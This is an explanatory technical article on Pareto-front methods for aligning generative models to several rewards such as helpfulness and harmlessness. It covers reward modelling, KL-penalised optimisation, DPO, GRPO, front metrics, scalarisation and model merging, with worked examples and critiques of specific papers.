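# Pareto-front methods for aligning generative models to several human preferences at once

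## What a Pareto front is and how generative models are tuned to preferences

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or video in response to a prompt. People want such a model to have several good qualities at once, but these often conflict. For example, a chatbot should help its user without doing harm, and a picture should match the prompt and look beautiful. Pareto-front methods look for a set of models instead of one best model. Any available model that beats a member of this set on one quality is worse than that member on another, and the user picks the member whose balance suits the purpose. The idea is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who around 1900 described states of an economy in which nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

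*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a steerable model, which takes the importance of each quality as part of its input. The researchers trained the model and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game from ducks to moose and bear. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave much the same list and added advice to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. Further training cannot determine which reply is best, because that depends on who runs the service and for whom.

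### From human choices to a reward model

Most people can say which of two answers helps them more, even though nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness. A reward model is a program, usually trained on such choices, that gives an output a score for one quality. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers then removed the last layer of a six-billion-parameter language model and trained the model to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

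The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that links scores to choices. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ on prompt x is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

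Preference training depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a reward's zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it at the mean score of the answers its labelers had written. The size of a point also varies between reward models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, therefore subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation before comparing helpfulness with harmlessness. Without some such step, giving two rewards a weight of one half each does not make them equally important, because the reward on the larger scale has more influence.

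The scores are also rough. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the labelers in the training data. People may not notice a small gain in such a score.

Some scores need no human choices. For example, a program can check whether the answer to a sum is right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes using a general language model as a judge, with written instructions on what to look for. Lambert reports that these judges tend to do worse on tests of reward models than models built for the purpose.

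### Tuning a model on the reward

Lambert divides a language model's training after the first, general stage into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning with reward models, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Pareto-front methods belong mostly to preference tuning. They use the same few training algorithms as other methods, all of which are designed around the same problem. A reward model is reliable only on outputs that resemble its training data, so a model optimised hard enough for a high score will drift toward bad outputs that score well, which Lambert calls over-optimisation.

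The usual protection is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the tuned model's output distribution away from the starting model's. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The best possible solution has a simple form, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose that the starting model gives two answers equally often and that one scores a point higher. With β at 1, the tuned model gives the better one 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the worse one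 turns up about once in 22,000 tries. The choice of β thus fixes how far any tuned model can travel, and two sets of models tuned with different values of β are answers to different problems.

InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, but within each update it stops rewarding a change once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Language models write in word fragments called tokens, and InstructGPT's version of PPO applies the KL penalty at every token. PPO needs a lot of memory and compute because the value model is often as large as the model being trained, as *A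 Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes after the last token, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) stresses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They turned the formula for the best solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. In a Bradley–Terry comparison that term cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs of answers,

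−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))),

and ordinary training can minimise it. Each step makes the winner more probable and the loser less, with the largest steps on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The authors' own experiments went up to six billion parameters, and there DPO did at least as well as PPO.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does reinforcement learning without a value model. The model generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL penalty still changes the parameters. The objective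 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes this penalty, but the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it.

All of these can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters while the network's original parameters stay fixed. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, which Lee and colleagues use, B and A together hold about half a million, or 3 per cent as many. That makes it practical to train several versions of one model, which many Pareto-front methods require.

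Most image and video generators are diffusion or flow models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using a network trained to predict the noise added to training pictures. In a flow model, the network gives the direction and speed at which a sample should move from noise to picture. Video models apply the same procedure to many frames together. The prompt influences every step. A reward model can score the finished picture or clip just as it scores text, and reinforcement learning treats the steps from noise to picture the way it treats tokens in a language model.

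Whatever the algorithm, tuning a model for one quality can make others worse. The InstructGPT team found that PPO lowered its models' scores on public language benchmarks, and mixed some of the original training back in to recover the lost performance. This kind of loss is called an alignment tax. It is the single-reward version of the trade-off that a Pareto front describes in full.

### Reward vectors, dominance and the front

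Suppose there are n reward models, r₁ to rₙ, one for each quality. For a generative model π, let Jᵢ(π) be the average of rᵢ over the prompts of interest and the answers π gives to them. The reward vector of π is J(π) = (J₁(π), …, Jₙ(π)).

Model π dominates model π′ if Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π′) for every i, with strict inequality for at least one i. The Pareto front is the set of reward vectors achieved by models that no other attainable model dominates. Some papers use the term for the models instead of their reward vectors, which rarely causes confusion.

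Five invented chatbots, with scores from 0 to 10, show how this works.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | none |
| B | 6 | 6 | none |
| C | 3 | 8 | none |
| D | 5 | 5 | B |
| E | 3 | 7 | C |

B dominates D because it scores one point higher on both measures. C dominates E even though they are equally helpful, because C is one point more harmless. B does not dominate E, because E is more harmless than B. That leaves A, B and C as the front, and moving from one of them to another raises one score and lowers the other. A looser definition, weak Pareto optimality, excludes only models that some other model beats on every score, so it would include E. The two definitions are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues give the looser one in words and the strict one in the formula beneath it.

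Checking dominance doesn't require deciding how much each quality matters, but choosing a model from the front does. That decision is usually expressed as a set of preference weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. The weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results. With equal weights, A scores 5, B scores 6 and C scores 5.5. D and E also score 5, although A is on the front and they are not. If w is the weight on helpfulness, A ranks first when w is above two thirds, C when it is below 0.4, and B in between. Every model on this front ranks first under some weights, but this is not true of every front, since some contain models that no weighted sum ever ranks first.

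Because the scores are averages, dominance holds only on average. B may well give worse answers than D to some prompts, and a user who cares mainly about those prompts would do better with D.

### The true front and the measured one

The front of the five models in the table could be found by inspection. For real systems, the attainable set includes every model that any amount of training could produce, and nobody can list them all. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that the true front is unknown and has meaning only relative to a training procedure, because a better starting model, better data, another algorithm or other settings could each improve the results. They therefore hold the procedure constant and compare the fronts that different methods reach within it.

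Papers plot a measured front, which consists of the undominated models among those actually tested. Xu and colleagues make a set of candidate models, score each one on a small validation set, discard those that another candidate dominates, and call the rest the Pareto frontier. Any finite set of models has such a front, however poor the models are. If A, B and C were removed from the table, D and E would become the front. "Pareto-optimal" in a paper's results therefore means undominated by the other models tested, which is a much weaker property than the term's definition suggests.

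Xu and colleagues define optimality by the latent rewards behind human preferences but, like everyone else, have to measure it with reward models. A model may therefore be Pareto-optimal by the reward models' scores but not by what people want. A partial check is to evaluate it with a held-out reward model that wasn't used in training. Sampling noise can also change the measured front. If D's true averages were 6.1 and 6.1, a short test could still place it below B, and the plot would show a different front than a longer test would.

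### When to choose the weights, and whose conflict it is

A developer can fix the preference weights before training, run one of the algorithms above on the weighted sum and obtain one compromise. This is the simplest form of joint training, in which a single run uses several rewards. To offer users a choice, the developer has to repeat the run for every set of weights. If the weights vary in steps of one tenth, two rewards need 11 runs, three need 66 and four need 286. Coarser steps need fewer runs, but Rame and colleagues cite the warning that small changes in preference can produce large changes in the best model.

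The alternative is to train first and choose the trade-off afterwards. One way is to tune several copies of the base model, called experts, on one reward each, then merge them by averaging their parameters in proportions that the user sets. A steerable model like that of Lee and colleagues needs no merging, because the user states the weights in the prompt. Rame and colleagues argue for choosing late on political as well as practical grounds, because setting the weights in advance leaves the decision to engineers and hides it from view. A user who can see the front can check how much a gain in harmlessness would reduce the other rewards before choosing.

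Combining several qualities into one overall judgement implicitly assigns them weights, early on and in a form that is hard to revise. InstructGPT, for example, had a single reward model and no explicit trade-off. Its labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those are, in the paper's words, "what we really care about". The team acknowledged the mismatch and left the harder design decisions to future work.

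So far the conflict has been between qualities. Xu and colleagues compared the helpfulness and harmlessness of paired answers from a public dataset of human preferences, and in a large share of the pairs, the more helpful answer was the less harmless one. A single person who cares about both qualities feels this conflict, and the front describes it well.

A Pareto front helps with only some conflicts between people. Suppose that two users accept every score in the table, but one puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and the other 0.2. The first should take A and the second C, and both get what they want. But if they disagree about which answers are harmful, they disagree about the scores themselves, and no choice of weights fixes that. An ordinary reward model averages over such disagreements. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, which suggests how much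 disagreement this averaging hides. Rame and colleagues say that opinions vary widely on aesthetics, politics and fairness. A developer could train a separate reward model for each group of people and add each group's score to the reward vector. The mathematics stays the same, and each point on the front becomes a compromise between groups, but the front does not determine who should choose the point.

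### Measuring a front

Two methods give two fronts, often with a different number of points, and researchers want one number for each. The most common is hypervolume, the area (or, with more than two rewards, the volume) of reward space that a front dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. For the front A, B, C, take the reference point (0, 0), with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical one. The dominated region has the outline of a staircase:

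- from helpfulness 0 to 3, the highest step is C's, at 8, which gives 3 × 8 = 24;
- from 3 to 6 it is B's, at 6, which gives 3 × 6 = 18;
- from 6 to 8 only A reaches, at 2, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

The hypervolume is 46. D and E add nothing because they lie inside the staircase. Without B the total falls to 34, without C to 40 and without A to 42, so B, the balanced model, contributes most. The position of the reference point affects these contributions and can change how two methods rank. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst value that any tested method reached on each reward. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use the worst values themselves. Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so a lower number is better in their paper.

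Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point of a reference front to the nearest point that a method found. Lower is better. If the reference front is A, B and C and a method found only A and B, the distances are 0, 0 and 3.6, and the result is 1.2. Nobody knows the true front, so Tan and colleagues build a reference front by pooling the undominated results of all the methods they tested. Adding a method to the comparison can therefore change the results of the others.

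Spread measures how far apart a front's extremes lie. Tan and colleagues define it as the square root of the mean squared range over the rewards. The invented front spans 5 points of helpfulness and 6 of harmlessness, so its spread is 5.5. A wide front can still be bad, so spread means little by itself.

The worst score over all weights is the lowest weighted sum that any user can end up with. For A, B and C it is 6, because a user who always takes the best of the three gets at least 6, and gets exactly 6 when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.4 and two thirds. For a steerable model, Lee and colleagues calculate this score from the model's answers at a grid of tested weights rather than at all possible weights.

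Reward scales are arbitrary, and changing them affects these measures differently. Doubling every helpfulness score, including the reference point's, doubles every hypervolume and leaves the ranking of methods unchanged. The same change can reverse a ranking by inverted generational distance, spread or worst score.

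## What can be proved about reaching the front

Most Pareto-front methods train on a weighted sum of the rewards. If every weight is positive and model π has the highest weighted sum w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ of all attainable models, then π is Pareto optimal. If another attainable model π′ dominated π, it would have a higher weighted sum because the weights are positive, which contradicts the assumption that π has the highest.

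The last step fails if a weight is zero. If we add a sixth chatbot, F, with helpfulness 8 and harmlessness 1 to the earlier table and put all the weight on helpfulness, F ties with A at 8, although A dominates F. For this reason, Lee and colleagues claim only weak Pareto optimality when some weight is zero. If only one model has the highest weighted sum, it is Pareto optimal even with zero weights, because any model that dominated it would have a sum at least as high.

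The proof assumes nothing about networks or the shape of the attainable set. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends it from sums to any overall score that improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. The proof applies only to a true maximiser, so a training run that stops short of one is not guaranteed to reach the front.

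### Undominated outputs that no weighted sum ranks first

A model can be on the Pareto front without maximizing any weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the model must always give the same one. None of the three dominates another, so all are on the front. With weight w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of w makes the third output the best.

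On a plot, points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means moving that line outward to the last attainable point. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies behind the segment that joins the other two, so whatever the weights, the line passes it before reaching the last attainable point. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) explains that, in general, weighted sums find only points on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the points. Chatbot B in the earlier table lies outside the segment from A to C, which is why equal weights ranked it first.

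Chebyshev scalarisation (many papers spell it Tchebycheff) can reach into the dent. It starts from an ideal point z, whose coordinates are the best attainable values of each reward taken separately. For each model one computes the weighted shortfalls from that point and keeps the largest. The model to choose is the one whose largest shortfall is smallest:

minimise over π the maximum over i of wᵢ · (zᵢ − Jᵢ(π)).

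In the example, the ideal point is (1, 1). With equal weights, the worst shortfalls are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so the third output wins. It wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

This rule can reach every point on the front, and *The Multi-Objective Polynomial Optimization* (2021) gives a short proof. For any Pareto-optimal model, weights inversely proportional to its shortfalls make all its weighted shortfalls equal. A model with a smaller worst weighted shortfall would then have to be better on every reward, and no such model exists. If the chosen model already attains the ideal value of one reward, putting all the weight on that reward works instead. Ties are again a problem for the converse, because they can let the rule select a model that is not on the front. With w at 0.6, an output scoring (0.4, 0.3) would have the same worst weighted shortfall as one scoring (0.4, 0.4).

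Developers rarely have the knowledge needed to apply the rule. The weights that lead to a given point exist, but *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) notes that nobody knows them beforehand. The ideal point is also unknown, and the experiments in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning with several objectives, use a running estimate of it. The maximum also has kinks, since the worst reward can change from one training step to the next, and this makes training slow and prone to oscillation. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization* therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which was the most robust choice in GraphAllocBench when the front had deep dents.

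### Random mixing fills the dents

If the model can randomize, it can give the first output half the time and the second output the other half, for average rewards of (0.5, 0.5). This dominates always giving the third output, which has rewards of (0.4, 0.4), so the third output is no longer on the front and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

The same works for any two models. Let a service send each prompt to π with probability λ and to π′ otherwise. Average reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers, so the service's reward vector is

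λ · J(π) + (1 − λ) · J(π′),

a point on the straight line between the two. Whenever two reward vectors are attainable, so is everything between them, which is what it means for a set to be convex. Through every boundary point of a convex set runs a line, or a plane if there are more rewards, that leaves the whole set on one side. Every Pareto-optimal reward vector therefore maximises some weighted sum. Some of the weights may have to be zero. If the front is a quarter-circle, for example, its end point (1, 0) comes out on top only when all the weight is on the first reward.

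A bound on the KL divergence from the starting model doesn't change this. The divergence of a mix of π and π′ is at most the average of their two divergences, weighted the same way, so if both policies satisfy the bound, every mix of them does too.

So a dent in a measured front needs another explanation. A random mix of two models' answers is itself a probability distribution over answers, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent it, and Lee and colleagues make coverage of the front conditional on enough capacity. Some models can't randomise, such as a language model set always to write its most probable answer. For such deterministic models, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which weighted sums miss part of the front. The optimisation may also have stopped too early or in the wrong place.

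Some users don't care about averages. Suppose the first output is a full set of dangerous instructions, the second is a refusal and the third is a cautious partial answer. The coin-tossing service gives the instructions to half its users and refuses the rest, and on average it beats the partial answer on both rewards. But someone who judges each answer by the lower of its two scores would rate every answer from that service at 0 and the partial answer at 0.4. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes such users from those who care about averages, and stresses that the usual Pareto front suits the second group because it is built on expected returns. It isn't obvious that averages are the right criterion for a chatbot that millions of people use once each.

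Qiu and colleagues also object that weighted sums give limited control over the result. In the coin example, any w above 0.5 leads to the first output and any w below 0.5 leads to the second. At exactly 0.5, every mix of the two ties, so no weight singles out the even mix, whereas Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights does.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty also restores control, because it makes the optimum unique for every set of weights. The formula for that optimum appeared earlier without a proof. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) has one that takes a few lines. Fix a prompt, and let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

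r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Now substitute this for the reward in the quantity that training maximises. The terms with π₀ cancel, and what remains is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same distribution. Hence π* is the unique best model.

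With several rewards, suppose that a developer has trained one expert per reward to this optimum, always from the same π₀ and with the same β. Expert i then has πᵢ(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β). For the weighted sum of the rewards, the optimum is

π_w(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)) / β).

Because the weights sum to one, π₀(y) equals π₀(y)^(w₁) · … · π₀(y)^(wₙ). Pairing each of these factors with its own reward gives

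π_w(y) ∝ π₁(y)^(w₁) · π₂(y)^(w₂) · … · πₙ(y)^(wₙ).

The optimum for any weights is the product of the experts' probabilities, each raised to its expert's weight, rescaled to sum to one, so no further training is necessary. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists this formula among others for different penalties and cites Shi and colleagues (2024) for the theory.

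The three outputs show how the product differs from a coin toss between the experts. If the starting model gives each output a third of the time and β is 0.1, each expert gives its highest-reward output 99.7 per cent of the time and the (0.4, 0.4) compromise 0.25 per cent of the time. A coin toss leaves the compromise at 0.25 per cent. The product with equal weights raises it to 16 per cent, with 42 per cent for each of the others, because each expert gives the other's highest-reward output almost no probability. The balance now shifts gradually with the weights. At w = 0.6, the first output has 79 per cent and the other two have about 11 per cent each.

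The coin toss has higher average rewards, 0.50 on both against 0.48 for the product. But its divergence from the starting model is also higher, 0.39 against 0.08, and after the penalty the product scores higher, 0.476 against 0.461. In general, when the weights are positive, no model with the same or a smaller divergence from π₀ dominates the penalised optimum, but a model with a larger divergence may.

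The formula also depends on the shared starting point. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that weighted penalties for departing from several starting models are equivalent to one penalty for departing from their rescaled geometric mean. A product of experts with different origins is therefore optimal for a blended starting model, which nobody may have wanted. If the experts share an origin but have different values of β, changing the exponents to wᵢβᵢ/β restores the intended reward weights, provided that the product also includes the power of π₀ that brings the total exponent to one. Rescaling the product requires a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible for long texts, so developers approximate it by mixing next-token probabilities.

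These results do not justify averaging the experts' parameters, which is a different operation. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that averaging can miss the optimum, using a two-layer network with three outputs and three experts. Output i earns only reward i. Merging the experts in proportions λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ gives the outputs probabilities proportional to exp(λ₁²), exp(λ₂²) and exp(λ₃²). The optimum for preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 requires exponents that increase in steps of 1/3, which no proportions summing to one can produce.

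This example appears under a heading that describes the merging methods as not Pareto-optimal, which is too strong. Merging in proportions of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 gives exactly the optimum for preference weights of 4/27, 7/27 and 16/27. Every merge of these experts is the penalised optimum for some set of weights, so the merged networks all lie on the penalised front. However, they cover only part of it, and a user who asks for one balance gets the optimum for a different one. Repeated merging during training is a separate procedure with its own convergence argument.

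### Floors instead of weights

Agnihotri and colleagues ask what a user is supposed to mean by "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe". A floor is easier to explain: make the model as helpful as possible, but keep harmlessness above a certain level. In symbols,

maximise J₁(π) subject to J₂(π) ≥ b₂, …, Jₙ(π) ≥ bₙ.

With the three outputs and a floor of 0.3 on the second reward, the solution is (0.4, 0.4), with no coin flip. More generally, every Pareto-optimal model solves this problem for some floors. If the floors are the model's own scores, any model that met them with a higher J₁ would dominate it. Conversely, a solution is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal only if it is unique, because two models can have the same J₁ and both meet the floors while one is better on a secondary reward. *DARC* (2026), which applies the idea to choosing among finished answers, asserts Pareto optimality without this exception,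 and its proof wrongly counts such a tie as a strict improvement. The problem has no solution if a floor is too high for any model to meet.

When models may randomise, floors and weights lead to the same solutions. The standard technique attaches a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 to each floor and maximises

J₁(π) + λ₂ · (J₂(π) − b₂) + … + λₙ · (Jₙ(π) − bₙ).

For fixed multipliers, the objective is a weighted sum of the rewards. Training raises a multiplier when its reward is below the floor and lowers it when the reward is above it, so the floors determine the weights.

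Agnihotri and colleagues' method, MOPO (the initials of their title), works like this on pairs of answers. It replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats one from a comparison model, so training needs no reward model. It keeps the KL penalty, and for given multipliers its best model has the exponential form derived above, with a weighted sum of win probabilities in place of r. MOPO's inner step therefore collapses several objectives into one number, which Agnihotri and colleagues criticise rival methods for doing, although MOPO adjusts the weights automatically during training.

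MOPO proves that its solution is Pareto optimal if the floors are chosen by comparison with points on the true front, but describes this condition as too conservative and too demanding to check. In practice, it departs from the theory and uses a schedule supported only by experiments. Every 500 steps, it replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent version of the model in training, and it sets the floors at 99.95 per cent of what that version achieved.

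### Pareto stationarity and the multiple-gradient method

All these results concern exact optima, and training a large network rarely finds one. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, point out that finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal solution is NP-hard when the objectives are not convex, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The usual substitute is Pareto stationarity. A model is Pareto stationary if no small change of its parameters improves every reward at once, judging by the gradients. If gᵢ is the gradient of Jᵢ, this is the same as saying that some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

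α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ = 0, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.

The multiple-gradient method, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, turns this condition into an algorithm. At each step it finds the weights α that make the average gradient d = α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ shortest. If d is zero, the model is stationary and training stops. Otherwise the parameters move slightly along d, and every reward rises because gᵢ · d is at least the squared length of d for every i. If gᵢ · d were smaller for some reward, shifting a little weight to that reward's gradient would make d even shorter.

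Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two rewards are (5, 1) and (−1, 1). A step along their plain average, (2, 1), raises the first reward at a rate of 11 but lowers the second at a rate of 1. The method instead steps along the shortest weighted average, (0, 1), which has weights 1/6 and 5/6 and raises both rewards at a rate of 1. The first reward improves more slowly, but the second no longer falls.

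The method may stop at a poor point, because stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient. At any local peak of helpfulness, g₁ is zero, so the condition holds when α puts all its weight on helpfulness, however harmful the answers are. The user also can't choose where on the front the method stops, because that depends on where it started. Zhang and colleagues also aim for stationarity, but they use Chebyshev scalarisation with weights that the user supplies. They prove that their measure of distance from stationarity shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, and that varying the weights explores the front.

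### Testing MOPO where the front is known

Since nobody knows a language model's true front, Agnihotri and colleagues built artificial problems in which the answer is known. In one, the prompt x and the answer y are just numbers between 0 and 1, with two alternative pairs of rewards:

- pair A: r₁ = eˣ + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y²
- pair B: r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x) / (1 + y))

They drew prompts and pairs of answers at random and used the Bradley–Terry model to pick the winners. Then they trained networks with DPO on four kinds of label: r₁ alone, r₂ alone, only the pairs on which both rewards agreed, and a weighted sum. For comparison, they computed a constrained solution that picks, for each x, the y with the highest r₁ among those with r₂ above a floor. In their plots, the constrained solution runs close to the true front, while the DPO networks miss large parts of it. MOPO's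 models also approach the front, and how close they get depends on the strength of the KL penalty. The paper gives no distances for any of these curves. Its appendix has a different formula for the winners from the one in the main text, presumably by mistake, since it would favour the worse answer under pair A's second reward, which is never positive.

The comparison is biased toward the constrained solution, which used the true reward functions, while the DPO networks had only noisy labels. It also can't show that weighted sums caused the DPO networks to do worse. In pair A, for a fixed x, the answers worth considering run from y = 0 to y = 0.25, because beyond that both rewards fall. Over this range the front bulges outward, so varying the weight would trace it.

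Pair B does have an inward curve, but choosing randomly between two answers there can give better average rewards than any single answer. At x = 0, the answer y = 0 scores (0, 0) and y = 1 scores (1, −0.69), so an even mix averages (0.5, −0.35). The only single answer with the same second reward, y = 0.41, has a first reward of just 0.17. If the plotted front consists of the best single answers, as the constrained formula suggests, a method's results can lie exactly on it and still be far from the best attainable averages.

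A second set of tests has no prompt and only three possible answers, which the starting model gives equal probability. The model in training consists of three numbers, and each run took 20,000 steps. When y₁ beat y₂ and y₃ on both qualities, MOPO converged on y₁. When y₁ and y₃ both beat y₂ and each beat the other on one quality, it gave y₁ and y₃ equal probability. In the last dataset, y₃ never appeared, and its probability fell as the KL penalty weakened.

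These outcomes are reasonable, but the tests are limited. In the second case, every mix of y₁ and y₃ is undominated, so an even split is one point on the front and gives no evidence that MOPO can reach the others. In the last case, the data contain no information about whether y₃ is good. Tests like these can expose errors in the derivation or the code but not the problems of real systems, because three free parameters can represent any distribution over three answers, every prompt also appears in training, and there is no reward model to introduce errors.

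The paper's tables only partly support its abstract's further claim that MOPO's language models Pareto-dominate the competition. On Zephyr-7b-beta, a model with seven billion parameters, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, while PARM, a rival method built on a single reward model that takes preferences into account, scored 0.45 and 0.48. On Mistral-7B, PARM led on helpfulness by 0.48 to 0.45, a gap no larger than the variation between runs, and the two methods tied on harmlessness at 0.47. With humour added as a third reward on Zephyr, MOPO led on helpfulness and humour, but PARM led on harmlessness by 0.23 to 0.17, so neither dominated the other.

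## Experiments that combine separately trained models

### One training run for every set of weights

The most direct way to map a front is to fix a grid of preference weights and train one model on each weighted sum of the rewards. The developer then picks the model that does best for a user's preference on validation prompts. Each run optimises exactly the trade-off it will serve, so researchers use this method as the standard for methods that need less compute. Lee and colleagues needed 102 GPU hours for eleven runs with two rewards, compared with 19 for training two experts.

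A method that uses the same training procedure but less compute can sometimes beat a separate training run at the preference weights that run was trained for, because real runs are noisy and stop early. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared separate runs with averaged models on long-form question answering, using three pairs of rewards. The separate runs reached hypervolumes of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16, while averages of two experts reached 0.28, 0.82 and 0.17. However, the separate runs left only two or three undominated points per pair and the averaged models ten or eleven, so part of the gap may come from the number of points. A method that matches separate training may still be well short of the true front, because the particular runs it was compared with may be too.

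### Averaging the experts' parameters

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, needs only one run per reward:

1. Start from one pre-trained model and tune a separate copy on each reward, changing nothing else between the runs. This gives experts with parameters θ₁ to θₙ.
2. Average the parameters, θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ, with coefficients that are non-negative and sum to one. Every choice of λ gives a new network without further training.
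3. Choose λ for the user. If the preference weights are known, they can serve as the coefficients. Otherwise, try a range of coefficients on validation samples and keep the best.

The result is one network of the original size, so it costs no more to run than the starting model.

There is no obvious reason why this should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. The averaging does in fact fail for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues state what they need as two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, which they define for every reward k as

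Jₖ(θ(λ)) ≥ λ₁Jₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙJₖ(θₙ).

The right-hand side is the average reward from sending each prompt to expert i with probability λᵢ. Averaging the parameters must therefore do at least as well as choosing an expert at random with these probabilities, which is a minimal requirement.

The second hypothesis, Pareto coverage, is much stronger. It holds that the averaged networks include a model for every point on the front attainable by the same training procedure. If so, some λ is optimal for any weighted sum a user might choose, although that λ may differ from the user's weights.

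Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately for quadratic rewards with the same axes of curvature, and they bound the reward that averaging can lose. A simple case shows why. Suppose that each reward has its peak at its own expert and falls away quadratically:

Jᵢ(θ) = cᵢ − (θ − θᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (θ − θᵢ),

where the matrix Hᵢ sets how steeply reward i falls in each direction. Such a function is concave, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values, which is the first hypothesis. For the second, set the gradient of the weighted sum to zero. The best parameters are

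θ = (w₁H₁ + … + wₙHₙ)⁻¹ (w₁H₁θ₁ + … + wₙHₙθₙ).

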